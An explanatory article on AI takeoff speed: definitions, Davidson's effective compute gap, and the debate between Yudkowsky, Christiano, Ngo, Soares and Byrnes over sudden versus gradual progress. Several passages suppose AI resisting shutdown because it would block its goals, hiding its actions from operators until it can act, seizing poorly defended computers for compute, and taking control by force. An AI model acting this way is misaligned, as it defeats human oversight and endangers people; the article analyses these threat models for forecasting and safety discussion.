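# Sudden or gradual takeoff, and the effective compute gap to AI that automates research

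## What takeoff, continuity and effective compute mean

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a sizeable part of human cognitive work to doing all of it, including science and research on AI itself. Researchers disagree about how long this period will last, and about whether AI will improve gradually or make most of its progress in one leap. A short takeoff would leave governments little time to react to early warnings. It would also make one company or country more likely to get far ahead before others can catch up.

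Writers define the start and end of takeoff differently. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), measures takeoff from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) measures it from human-level AI, roughly where Davidson stops, to AI far above human level. The same person could therefore consistently forecast a one-year takeoff on Bostrom's definition and a ten-year takeoff on Davidson's. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* also distinguishes takeoff from AI "timelines", the number of years until advanced AI arrives.

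### Duration and jumps

The usual words for takeoff, "fast" and "slow", conflate how long the transition takes with whether it contains a jump. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano popularised "slow takeoff" for a transition without jumps, but many people took it to mean a long one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the term for causing this confusion. In a smooth takeoff, AI at every stage helps to build the next AI, so the end may come sooner than in a sharp takeoff, where AI contributes little to its own development until late.

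A commenter on the LessWrong post gave an example of a takeoff that is both smooth and short. In it, training the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), and training superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Developers might need a long time to afford either, and progress along the way could be perfectly smooth. But superintelligence takes only about 3.3 times as much compute, so the two systems might arrive a year apart.

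*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, defines a discontinuity as a very large and sudden gain in capability, well beyond what the earlier trend would predict. Davidson defines a substantial discontinuity as more than ten years of progress, at the previous rate, on a single occasion. Rapid progress is still continuous if it follows the earlier trend. For example, if an ability has doubled every month for two years, another doubling next month is continuous progress.

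The boundary between sudden and gradual takeoff is still a matter of degree. *Modelling Continuous Progress* describes a simple model with a parameter *d* for how abruptly AI becomes able to improve itself. At zero there is no self-improvement, and at infinity capability rises in a vertical step. Every value in between gives a continuous curve, which gets steeper as *d* grows and, if steep enough, will look like a step to anyone who checks only once a year.

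An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI progress until that progress becomes nearly vertical. An explosion and a discontinuity can occur together or separately. A new method might lift AI to human level in one step and leave later progress at an ordinary pace, or the loop might build up without any single large step. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* classifies the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting both, Christiano as expecting an explosion without a discontinuity, and the economist Robin Hanson as expecting neither.

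### Effective compute

To say how far apart two AI systems are, one needs a unit of distance. Effective compute combines the amount of computation that goes into training a system with the quality of the algorithms that use it. For the largest training run at a given time, Davidson writes it as a product:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Doubling software efficiency means that the algorithms do with one FLOP what used to take two. In this scheme, that counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

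Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* puts the rental price of an A100 chip at about $1 an hour and its performance at about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which works out to 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that rate, $10 million buys 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To see how the product changes, suppose a developer starts with that budget and a software efficiency of 1. Over the next four years, its budget grows tenfold, chips deliver twice as many FLOP per dollar, and algorithms become five times as efficient.

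| Ingredient | Growth over four years | In orders of magnitude | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | × 10 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| FLOP per dollar | × 2 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Software efficiency | × 5 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| Effective compute | × 100 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The chips perform 20 times as many operations as before, but effective compute has grown by a factor of 100, to 3.6 × 10²⁶. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a factor of 100 is two OOMs and a factor of 10,000 is four.

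The OOMs add because the factors multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For the same reason, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of its three ingredients. This is exact for continuously compounded rates but approximate for yearly percentages. For example, if one ingredient grows 10% in a year, another grows 20% and the third is unchanged, effective compute grows 32%, slightly more than the 30% sum.

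Effective compute rests on the strong assumption that better algorithms can be converted into an equivalent amount of extra compute. Davidson supposes that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, given a few years for experts to experiment with it. Later algorithms then only reduce the compute needed, so that one FLOP with 2025 software might be equivalent to ten with 2020 software. If human-level AI depends on an idea that no amount of 2020-style training could replace, the measure fails at human-level AI, where it matters most. The formula also leaves out data and training environments. Davidson lists both points among the framework's limitations.

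### The effective compute gap

The effective compute gap that AI has to cross during takeoff is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of them. Davidson calls it the "effective FLOP gap" and estimates it at about four orders of magnitude, with wide uncertainty.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. This includes nearly all office work, as well as the part of a plumber's job spent looking at a leak and deciding what to do about it. Tasks count in proportion to what people earned by doing them in 2020, so an hour of a surgeon's planning counts more than an hour of routine data entry, and AI cannot reach 20% by mastering many tasks that nobody pays for.

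Davidson calls the 20% figure fairly arbitrary. With a threshold of 5%, a one-off success such as self-driving vehicles could be enough to mark the start of takeoff. With a threshold of 50%, AI might already be transforming the economy, and much of the period worth studying would be over. Twenty per cent also corresponds to a recognisable economic event. World output is around $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for human labour, so AI that took over a fifth of that labour could add roughly $10 trillion a year.

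AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to software and workflow, and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. This excludes tasks that AI can perform only in a demonstration. It also excludes cases where the changes take too long, such as a system that could process insurance claims only after the insurer had spent three years rebuilding its records.

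Being able to perform a task also differs from automating it. If a company trains a system that can do half of all cognitive work but has only enough chips to run one copy, AI has automated almost none of that work. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of email. If people write a billion emails a day, AI automates email only once enough copies are running to write more than a billion equally good ones a day. The effective compute gap concerns what AI can perform, while Davidson's forecasts in years concern what it could automate. In his simulations, AI mostly becomes able to perform tasks and to automate them at around the same time, because by the time developers can train such a system, they usually have ample compute to run it.

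### Three ways for the transition to be sudden

Takeoff lasts roughly as long as the effective compute gap divided by the average speed of crossing it. At half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a gap of one OOM takes two years to cross. If the gap is small, takeoff is short even if the pace of AI development doesn't change, because a modestly larger training run is enough to turn a system that can do a fifth of the work into one that can do all of it.

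AI can also cross a wide gap quickly. Four OOMs take eight years at half an OOM a year, but two years at two OOMs a year. The pace might rise because investors put much more money into training, or because AI does more and more of the research that improves chips and algorithms. Davidson's simulation is largely an attempt to estimate how much that feedback shortens the time needed to cross the gap.

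The third possibility is that capability jumps at some point along the gap. Suppose AI can perform 20% of tasks at the start, 30% after three and a half OOMs, and all of them after a little more. Such a takeoff could last years when measured from the 20% mark, yet leave almost no time between limited AI and AI that can do any cognitive job. A jump might also come from an algorithmic discovery. One that multiplied software efficiency by 1,000 would cover three OOMs at once. Davidson's model leaves out such jumps because it assumes that capability improves continuously with research effort, though Davidson allows for them in a separate adjustment.

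How much AI improves with each order of magnitude of compute helps us estimate the size of the effective compute gap, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research help us estimate how quickly AI would cross it. An argument for a jump needs evidence of breaks in past trends, or a reason to expect a future one.

### Capabilities, economic impact and research

All these definitions concern what AI can do. Its effect on the world may grow at a different pace, so the *Takeoff speeds report* separates a takeoff of capabilities from a takeoff of impact. Even if capabilities took off within a year, regulation and caution could spread the economic effects over decades. Impact could also take off faster than capabilities if firms adopt strong AI with less delay than they adopted weak AI. In the extreme case, rules keep AI out of the economy until a system with goals hostile to human interests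 takes control by force, and the whole impact comes at once.

Economic impact is easier to measure. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, for example, is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses "takeoff speed" only for how fast the economy grows once human-level AI has matured. But output reflects gains in capability late and only weakly. Building houses still takes bricks and machines, and the *Takeoff speeds report* notes that going from 100 billion human-level AI systems to a trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two.

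AI software research consists of thinking, programming and running experiments on computers, so all of it can take place inside a data centre. Most other science also needs physical experiments, which require laboratories and equipment that extra thinking can't provide. AI might therefore automate AI research well before it automates science as a whole. Davidson assumes a modest head start, in which AI may already have automated, say, 40% of tasks in AI software and chip research by the time it can readily automate 20% of tasks in the economy.

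Software research also has a physical limit, since a thousand times as many AI researchers would still share the same chips for their experiments. Estimates of how much such limits would hold back progress are largely guesswork. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited human-level AI, with no extra equipment, would raise world output about sixfold and speed up research on computer hardware about a hundredfold.

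### Two measures of capability

Nobody can directly measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, so researchers use indirect measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, so models from different years can be compared even after the older tests have become too easy. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together from test scores alone, with no assumptions about compute or release dates. A high score does not guarantee that a model is useful at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the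 index and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

The time horizon, a metric from the evaluation nonprofit METR, measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon of two hours means that a model should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. It does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours, or that it can do any two-hour job, since most of the tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's update of November 2026 added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially but that models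 remained weaker at work requiring judgment. AI models designed new evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

Neither scale is enough alone to define a jump. When the ECI was launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, but equal multiples of the time horizon need not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that quickly made the easier gain would appear to jump on a chart of time horizons, even though the difficulty of the tasks it could do had risen much less.

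## The case for a sudden transition at a threshold

On the threshold view, AI improves for years without transforming much, then reaches a critical level or gains a missing ingredient and quickly becomes vastly more capable. Yudkowsky set out this view in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), an essay from a debate with Hanson. He expected AI to "go FOOM" but thought no equation could predict the course of the process. In the longer *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he allowed anything from seconds to years between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence.

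A sudden transition might come with little economic warning. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's written debate (2021), Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no period of very rapid growth first.

Several separate arguments support the threshold view, and most of them do not need AI to improve itself.

### The step from chimpanzee to human

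Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and most of their brain anatomy, and their lineages separated only a few million years ago. Yet only humans have built nuclear reactors and landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky infers that at some points in the space of possible minds, a few adjustments turn a mediocre design into an extraordinary one. AI developers may come upon such a point too.

In 2008 Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion, because a few million years is long enough for many complex adaptations, and human intelligence might be the sum of a long series of improvements. He made a stronger case in the 2013 report. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, each step towards the human brain should have taken natural selection far longer than the step before, and he found no sign of that in the fossil record. The human brain is also only about four times the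 size of a chimpanzee's, so the gain in intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in size.

Yudkowsky applies this to engineering. Suppose it takes 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, an extinct human relative. Yudkowsky would be astonished if the step from there to *Homo sapiens* took another 90, because evolution needed far more time to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from *Homo erectus* to us. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar comparison, which it calls forced. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the decades since AI research began in 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzee and human correspond to about one year.

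One objection is that the species differ mostly in culture. Humans can talk and write, so knowledge accumulates across billions of people and many centuries, and no single human brain could have produced a Moon landing. Language may be a one-time gain, in which case smarter AI would not get another of that size. Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed such a threshold but doubts that they are 99% of the way over it. AI systems could copy a skill directly from one to another or make a thousand duplicates of their best physicist, neither of which people can do.

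Christiano's reply is more influential. He argues that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that left more offspring, and a talent for science or for building on other people's knowledge did little for that. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for a long time. Once such talents began to help them leave more offspring, selection took up the changes quickly. The jump was in an ability that evolution had not been optimising. AI developers optimise for usefulness all along, so they should make each improvement as it becomes available. The Astral Codex Ten post compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales leap overnight when it finally hires one, but few companies would make that mistake.

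In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that this reply depends on two claims: that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. Ngo gives the first claim a probability of 50% and the second 30%.

Ngo doubts the first claim because culture may have been of little use to chimpanzees. If an animal copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of copying breaks on average at the tenth attempt. At 95%, it breaks at the twentieth, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill lasts. Culture might then become valuable abruptly once memory and social skills are good enough, regardless of what evolution selects for. A commenter objected that this shows a jump in how well each skill spreads, but not in how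 many skills a species can pass on. Ngo agreed that the argument was not conclusive.

The second claim holds only if developers don't overlook simple improvements for long, and Ngo points out that AI researchers have overlooked them before. The field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critique *Perceptrons*. Researchers also understand little of what happens inside the networks they train, and may be unable to specify the abilities they want. They might train AI on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over. General intelligence could then arise as a by-product, much as it did in evolution.

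In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this misses Christiano's point. Shah gave the example of a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it unusually fast because of years of physics. The student's ability in algebra jumps, but only because the student had been trying to learn physics instead. Shah argued that developers who judged AI by its usefulness would see continuous progress, even if they were no better at optimising than evolution.

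Ngo and Shah traced their disagreement to a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for many generations, always selecting those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than that of our ancestors, while Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a jump similar to the one our ancestors made. Despite the low probabilities, Ngo moved only a little towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the argument covers a small part of what matters.

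Yudkowsky replies to Christiano that the jump from chimpanzees to humans still shows what is possible. Evolution selected human brains for chipping flint and outwitting rivals, yet they can also do nuclear engineering, so some small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must open up a very wide range of skills. But Yudkowsky concedes that progress should follow a somewhat different curve when developers aim for generality. The human example is therefore still good evidence that a small change can have enormous effects, but weak evidence that AI developers will not use partial versions of that change first.

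### A missing ingredient

The chimpanzee example illustrates a broader argument. Suppose many intellectual skills depend on a common core, and that a system without the core can still do well at particular tasks by shallower means. Adding the core would then improve many skills at once, and past progress on the separate tasks would give little warning. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compares this to a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone fits the last gear.

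Yudkowsky notes that the comparison can't be literally true of evolution, because all our ancestors had to be working animals. Still, something must have changed. One candidate is reflection, the brain's ability to model and control itself. Another is motivation, since our ancestors may simply have become more curious and used their brainpower differently. If so, AI developers could give their systems the right motivation from the start, and AI would be more capable at early stages than evolutionary history suggests, with no jump later.

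Yudkowsky also gave examples from technology in his 2021 debate with Christiano. These include fission weapons, the transformer architecture behind modern language models, and two systems from the AI company DeepMind: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 combined many techniques that had precedents elsewhere, and Yudkowsky thinks that only DeepMind knew how to put them together. The result surprised specialists even after the success of the first AlphaFold. But AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 each work in a single domain, so they show that combining methods can produce a leap at one task, which is far less than a leap across most cognitive work.

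Christiano's answer about optimisation applies here too, since companies competing to make useful AI have a strong incentive to look for missing ingredients. Ngo responds that the value of a late discovery depends on how much compute is available. If insight and compute are substitutes, steady growth in compute smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas. If they are complements, that growth amplifies the irregularity. An idea that would have made a modest difference on a thousand chips could make an enormous one on a hundred thousand, so the longer researchers overlook it, the larger the jump when they find it. Ngo thinks insight and compute have probably become more complementary in AI, because researchers now use insights mainly to get more out of compute.

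Yudkowsky described the AI of 2021, such as the language model GPT-3, as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". Language models have become much more capable since then, largely by building on the same foundations. This makes it harder to argue that AI needs the missing core to do valuable work in many fields. A core could still exist and produce a jump later, but from a higher level of capability.

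### The sharp left turn

Soares makes the missing-ingredient argument more specific in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares predicts that a team will at some point build an AI whose skills carry over to situations very unlike those in its training. The prediction is that this AI will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world almost single-handedly. It probably won't have been trained for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

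Soares calls this change a "sharp left turn". He expects it because he thinks accurate thinking has a simple underlying structure, much as arithmetic underlies every problem about counting apples. Many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about reasoning and planning, so AI systems trained in different ways should converge on them. Soares compares these abilities to a well that systems slide into once developers push them far enough.

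No similar force pulls an AI's goals towards what its developers want, so Soares expects safety training that worked on weaker systems to fail just as AI's abilities improve sharply. For instance, an AI might learn to let its operators switch it off, but later reason well enough about its situation to recognise that being switched off would stop it from achieving its goals. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI, and is mostly pessimistic.

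A sudden transition does not require self-improvement. AI that redesigns itself could cause one, but Soares points out that humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

One objection is that some larger organisation, such as a government, would already have a slightly weaker AI and could use it to keep the first dangerous one in check. Soares answers with the human precedent again. Animal records for airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity rose slowly before humans. Human machines then broke them all by a wide margin, and there was no slightly weaker species to compete with humans. This answer has the same weakness as the chimpanzee argument. Soares acknowledges that critics such as Christiano have replies, but states the position without defending it against them. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind. But Soares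 also admits that most of the advance evidence is already in, so people who doubt the prediction now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late.

Yudkowsky and Soares presented these ideas to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which also compares human and chimpanzee brains.

### A new, brain-like paradigm

In the series *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes instead expects superintelligence to come from a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, one that learns roughly the way the human brain does, and doubts that today's language models will get there. Humans mastered farming, calculus and spaceflight with a cortex that evolved before any of them existed. Byrnes concludes from this that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method exists and has yet to be discovered.

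On this view, the jump follows from how such a system would develop. Language models became useful early because they learn by imitating an enormous amount of human writing. A system that had to work things out for itself would lack that head start, and its early versions would look unimpressive beside existing products. By the time it attracted attention, it would have most of what it needed to surpass people. Little further research would therefore separate a version that seems irrelevant from a superintelligent one, even if AI did none of that research.

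Evidence from language models bears less on this argument than on the others, because Byrnes does not expect the new method to continue their trend. That also makes the argument harder to test. A gradualist can reply that new methods usually need years of refinement, and that a promising one would attract money and engineers well before it was complete. Language models might also have automated much cognitive work by then. In that case, the new method's arrival could still be sudden and dangerous, but it would no longer be the step from limited AI to AI that can do every cognitive task.

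### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's remaining route to a sudden takeoff does depend on AI improving AI. He starts by comparing this process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons. The multiplier *k* is the average number of new neutrons that result from each one. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows exponentially if *k* is above one.

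To apply this to AI, suppose researchers make 100 improvements to a system. Each improvement then helps the system find *k* more, each of those helps it find another *k*, and so on.

| Multiplier *k* | Total after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 651 | 995 | 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,594 | 116,391 | about 13.8 million |

If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 more, 100 improvements lead to 90 more, then 81, then about 73, and the total never gets past 1,000. At an average of 1.0, every round adds another 100. At 1.1, each round is 10% larger than the last. After ten rounds, the total at 1.1 is only about two and a half times the total at 0.9, but after a hundred rounds it is nearly 14,000 times as large.

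In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky concludes that an AI redesigning itself should either run out of improvements quickly or "go FOOM". Steady progress at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which Yudkowsky thinks is unlikely.

A commenter on the essay replied that exponential growth can have any rate, including a slow one. The table supports this, since with a multiplier of 1.1 the size of each round doubles about every seven rounds. That is about seven years if a round takes a year, but about a week if it takes a day. Yudkowsky had told a different commenter that the range of possible speeds is vast and only a narrow part of it would seem gradual to people.

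The first human-made chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows how much the speed of growth depends on how quickly neutrons are released. According to Yudkowsky, its multiplier was 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came from atoms that took time to break down. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same multiplier on their own, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

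Yudkowsky expects short rounds for AI because a system could rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for a new chip factory. But software research needs experiments, which take time and compete for the same chips. If each round includes a training run of several months, a multiplier slightly above one gives a fast but visible acceleration.

The multiplier may also stay below one. For many computing problems, each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computation. An AI that faced such returns would soon stall, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". His evidence against this is again that human intelligence did not require an exponentially larger brain. That rules out extremely steep growth in the computation required, but we would need to measure the returns to research to know whether the multiplier for AI research is 0.9 or 1.1.

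Christiano accepts that AI will eventually speed up its own development a great deal; the dispute is over how suddenly this will begin. In a reply quoted in the Astral Codex Ten post, he argues that developers will have AI that is only mediocre at improving itself before they have AI that excels at it. The arithmetic of chain reactions supports him if the multiplier rises gradually. The original 100 improvements eventually become 1,000 at a multiplier of 0.9, 10,000 at 0.99, and 100,000 at 0.999, so AI would already be contributing most of the progress well before the process could sustain itself.

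For a sudden start, something has to raise the multiplier quickly. Yudkowsky suggests this could happen if the AI came to understand AI research as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject, or if it suddenly gained a lot of computing power. He imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times as much compute makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five. Each later improvement also has a larger effect because it runs on far more hardware, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction.

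A sudden 10,000-fold increase in a developer's computing power was easier to imagine in 2008 than it is now. A developer that already trains its models on 100,000 advanced chips would need a billion of them, and the world does not have that many. Smaller sudden increases are still possible, and so is a sudden gain in research skill.

### Smooth inputs and abrupt effects

Yudkowsky's last argument is that a precursor with 95% of an extremely capable AI's technology may have less than 10% of its impact. People often expect gradual change because they think a slightly less capable AI will come first and have nearly as large an effect on the world. Yudkowsky agrees that such an AI will come first but disputes that its effect will be nearly as large. An hour before Fermi's pile became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. No cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's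 ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier.

A sudden transition could happen in several ways. The final insight may matter more than all those before it, or the world may respond only once AI passes some level of ability. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that wants to act against its operators. It has reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, but it can act once it can hide everything, so a small gain in skill completely changes its behaviour. Regulation can also hold back the effects of weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval and production take months.

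Whether the transition looks sudden also depends on how progress is measured. The Astral Codex Ten post imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. Anyone without the right measure would see a sudden break, even though the growth was steady throughout.

Gradualists can argue that AI has many uses, each of which may have its own threshold, and that if the thresholds lie at different levels, the total effect rises smoothly. Ngo also notes that an animal must have every ability it needs to survive, whereas an AI that can do most of a job is already valuable if a person does the rest. This makes a jump in ordinary economic value less likely. It is less reassuring about an AI that hides its intentions, because nobody would be helping it with the parts it can't do.

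There are plenty of examples on both sides, so examples will not settle the matter. Chess programs, computers and ships all improved gradually. Yudkowsky says he aims only to show that smooth technical progress does not guarantee smooth effects. The examples are enough for that, but they do not establish how likely an abrupt effect is.

### What the arguments imply for effective compute

The arguments all support a sudden transition, but they have different implications for the effective compute gap, which is the increase in effective compute needed to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.

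| Argument | Implied gap | Must AI improve AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee to human | Close to zero | No |
| Missing ingredient, sharp left turn | A steep stretch within the gap, or one large algorithmic step | No |
| Brain-like paradigm | Perhaps impossible to cross with the old methods, and small with the new one | No |
| Chain reaction | Any size, crossed at increasing speed | Yes |
| Smooth inputs, abrupt effects | Any size, with the jump in impact | No |

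Human brains are four times the size of chimpanzee brains, a difference of 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs). At half an OOM a year, AI developers would cover that in about 14 months, compared with eight years for Davidson's central estimate of four OOMs. Davidson's gap would correspond to only part of the step from chimpanzee to human, because it starts at 20% of paid cognitive work and a chimpanzee can do far less than that. But Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between the species to better brain algorithms, which count as software efficiency. Nobody knows how many OOMs those algorithms are worth, and the comparison implies a tiny gap only if they are worth few.

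Even if the gap is wide, a missing ingredient could make AI's abilities rise steeply only near the end of it. At the same pace, AI would cross the last 0.2 of four OOMs in less than five months. If most abilities arrived in those months, there would be little warning during the seven and a half years before them.

In a chain reaction, the gap stays the same width, but developers cross it faster and faster. If the pace starts at half an OOM a year and doubles after each OOM, the four OOMs take two years, one year, six months and three months. The whole crossing takes three years and nine months, instead of eight years at a constant pace, and involves no jump. A chain reaction therefore supports a short takeoff more directly than it supports a discontinuous one.

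Yudkowsky would object to any fixed figure for the compute that AI needs. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky argues that better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of hardware can achieve, so "there is no calculable constant threshold to be crossed". Effective compute accounts for better algorithms, but it can't account for a method like the one Byrnes expects if the old methods couldn't match it with any amount of compute. Measurements of how much today's models gain from each OOM can test the claim that the gap is small, but they provide almost no evidence about a method that nobody has found.

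## The case for gradual progress

Gradualists expect AI to transform the world in many steps, rather than in a single leap from limited AI to AI that can do everything. Hanson and Christiano argue that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has nearly as much impact. Many economists argue instead that work that still depends on people is a bottleneck, which limits the gains from automating everything else.

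The two arguments lead to different forecasts. Christiano expects economic growth to become explosive within years of AI's first large effects, while economists who stress bottlenecks mostly expect a modest acceleration over decades.

### Weaker predecessors

Hanson defended gradualism in the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. Hanson also makes more detailed claims, such as that intelligence is messy and has many parts. Christiano disagrees with many of these and thinks they distract from the main point.

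The main argument for gradual progress has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so it comes earlier. The second is that this version has almost as much impact, making the economy grow almost as fast and giving its owner almost as much military power. If both premises are true, weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time extremely powerful AI arrives.

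Christiano supports this by arguing that investors have a strong reason not to wait for the most powerful system. If a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised $5 billion six months earlier to train a weaker one that would transform the economy, and earned enormous profits in the meantime.

The same reasoning applies to AI that improves itself. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that if some AI could reach superintelligence in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month and would have taken off first. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and sees no reason this would happen only once AI can double its abilities in ten seconds.

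Yudkowsky aims most of his counterexamples, such as Bitcoin, Fermi's reactor and the step from chimpanzee to human, at the premise about impact. Christiano also argues that if general intelligence is so useful, developers will accept higher costs and lower speed to get it early. The first general AI would then be slow or weak in other ways. Yudkowsky finds this very plausible but doubts that it would add much time, because someone could then give the same system a hundred times as much compute.

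### People fill the gaps

Gradualists also expect a smooth transition because people can do whatever AI can't. Suppose ten people in a workshop each do one of ten equally demanding steps, and every product needs all ten. A machine takes over one step at almost no cost. If the worker it replaces goes home, output stays the same, because the other nine people work no faster. If that worker helps with the remaining steps, output rises by a ninth.

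As the machine learns more steps, more people share the ones that are left. Output doubles once the machine can do five steps, and reaches five times its original level at eight steps and ten times at nine. The machine takes over gradually, and each new skill is valuable long before the machine can do the whole job.

But the curve becomes steep near the end. When the machine learns the tenth step, only the supply of machines limits output. Christiano expects this last change to be modest too, because AI should already be able to do the remaining work tolerably well by the time people leave a process altogether. That is true if AI gets better at the last step gradually, but not if it suddenly goes from being unable to do the step to doing it well. Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's description doesn't fit how cars replaced horses or how computers overtook people at Go.

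### The doubling test

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, almost any path would pass, because output usually also doubles over the four years that end with a one-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3–4% that was usual in the 2010s. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

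Here are two invented paths for world output, in trillions of dollars. Both start at 100.

| Year | Growth on path A | Output on path A | Growth on path B | Output on path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 104 | 4% | 104 |
| 2 | 6% | 110 | 4% | 108 |
| 3 | 10% | 121 | 4% | 112 |
| 4 | 15% | 139 | 4% | 117 |
| 5 | 22% | 170 | 6% | 124 |
| 6 | 33% | 226 | 10% | 136 |
| 7 | 50% | 339 | 25% | 171 |
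| 8 | 100% | 679 | 150% | 426 |

On path A, output more than doubles between the end of year 2 and the end of year 6, and doesn't double within a single year until year 8, so path A passes Christiano's test. On path B, output also doubles within year 8, but it grows by only 52% over the four years before that, so path B fails. Path B still includes a year of clearly abnormal 25% growth before the explosion, so a takeoff can fail the test and still give some economic warning.

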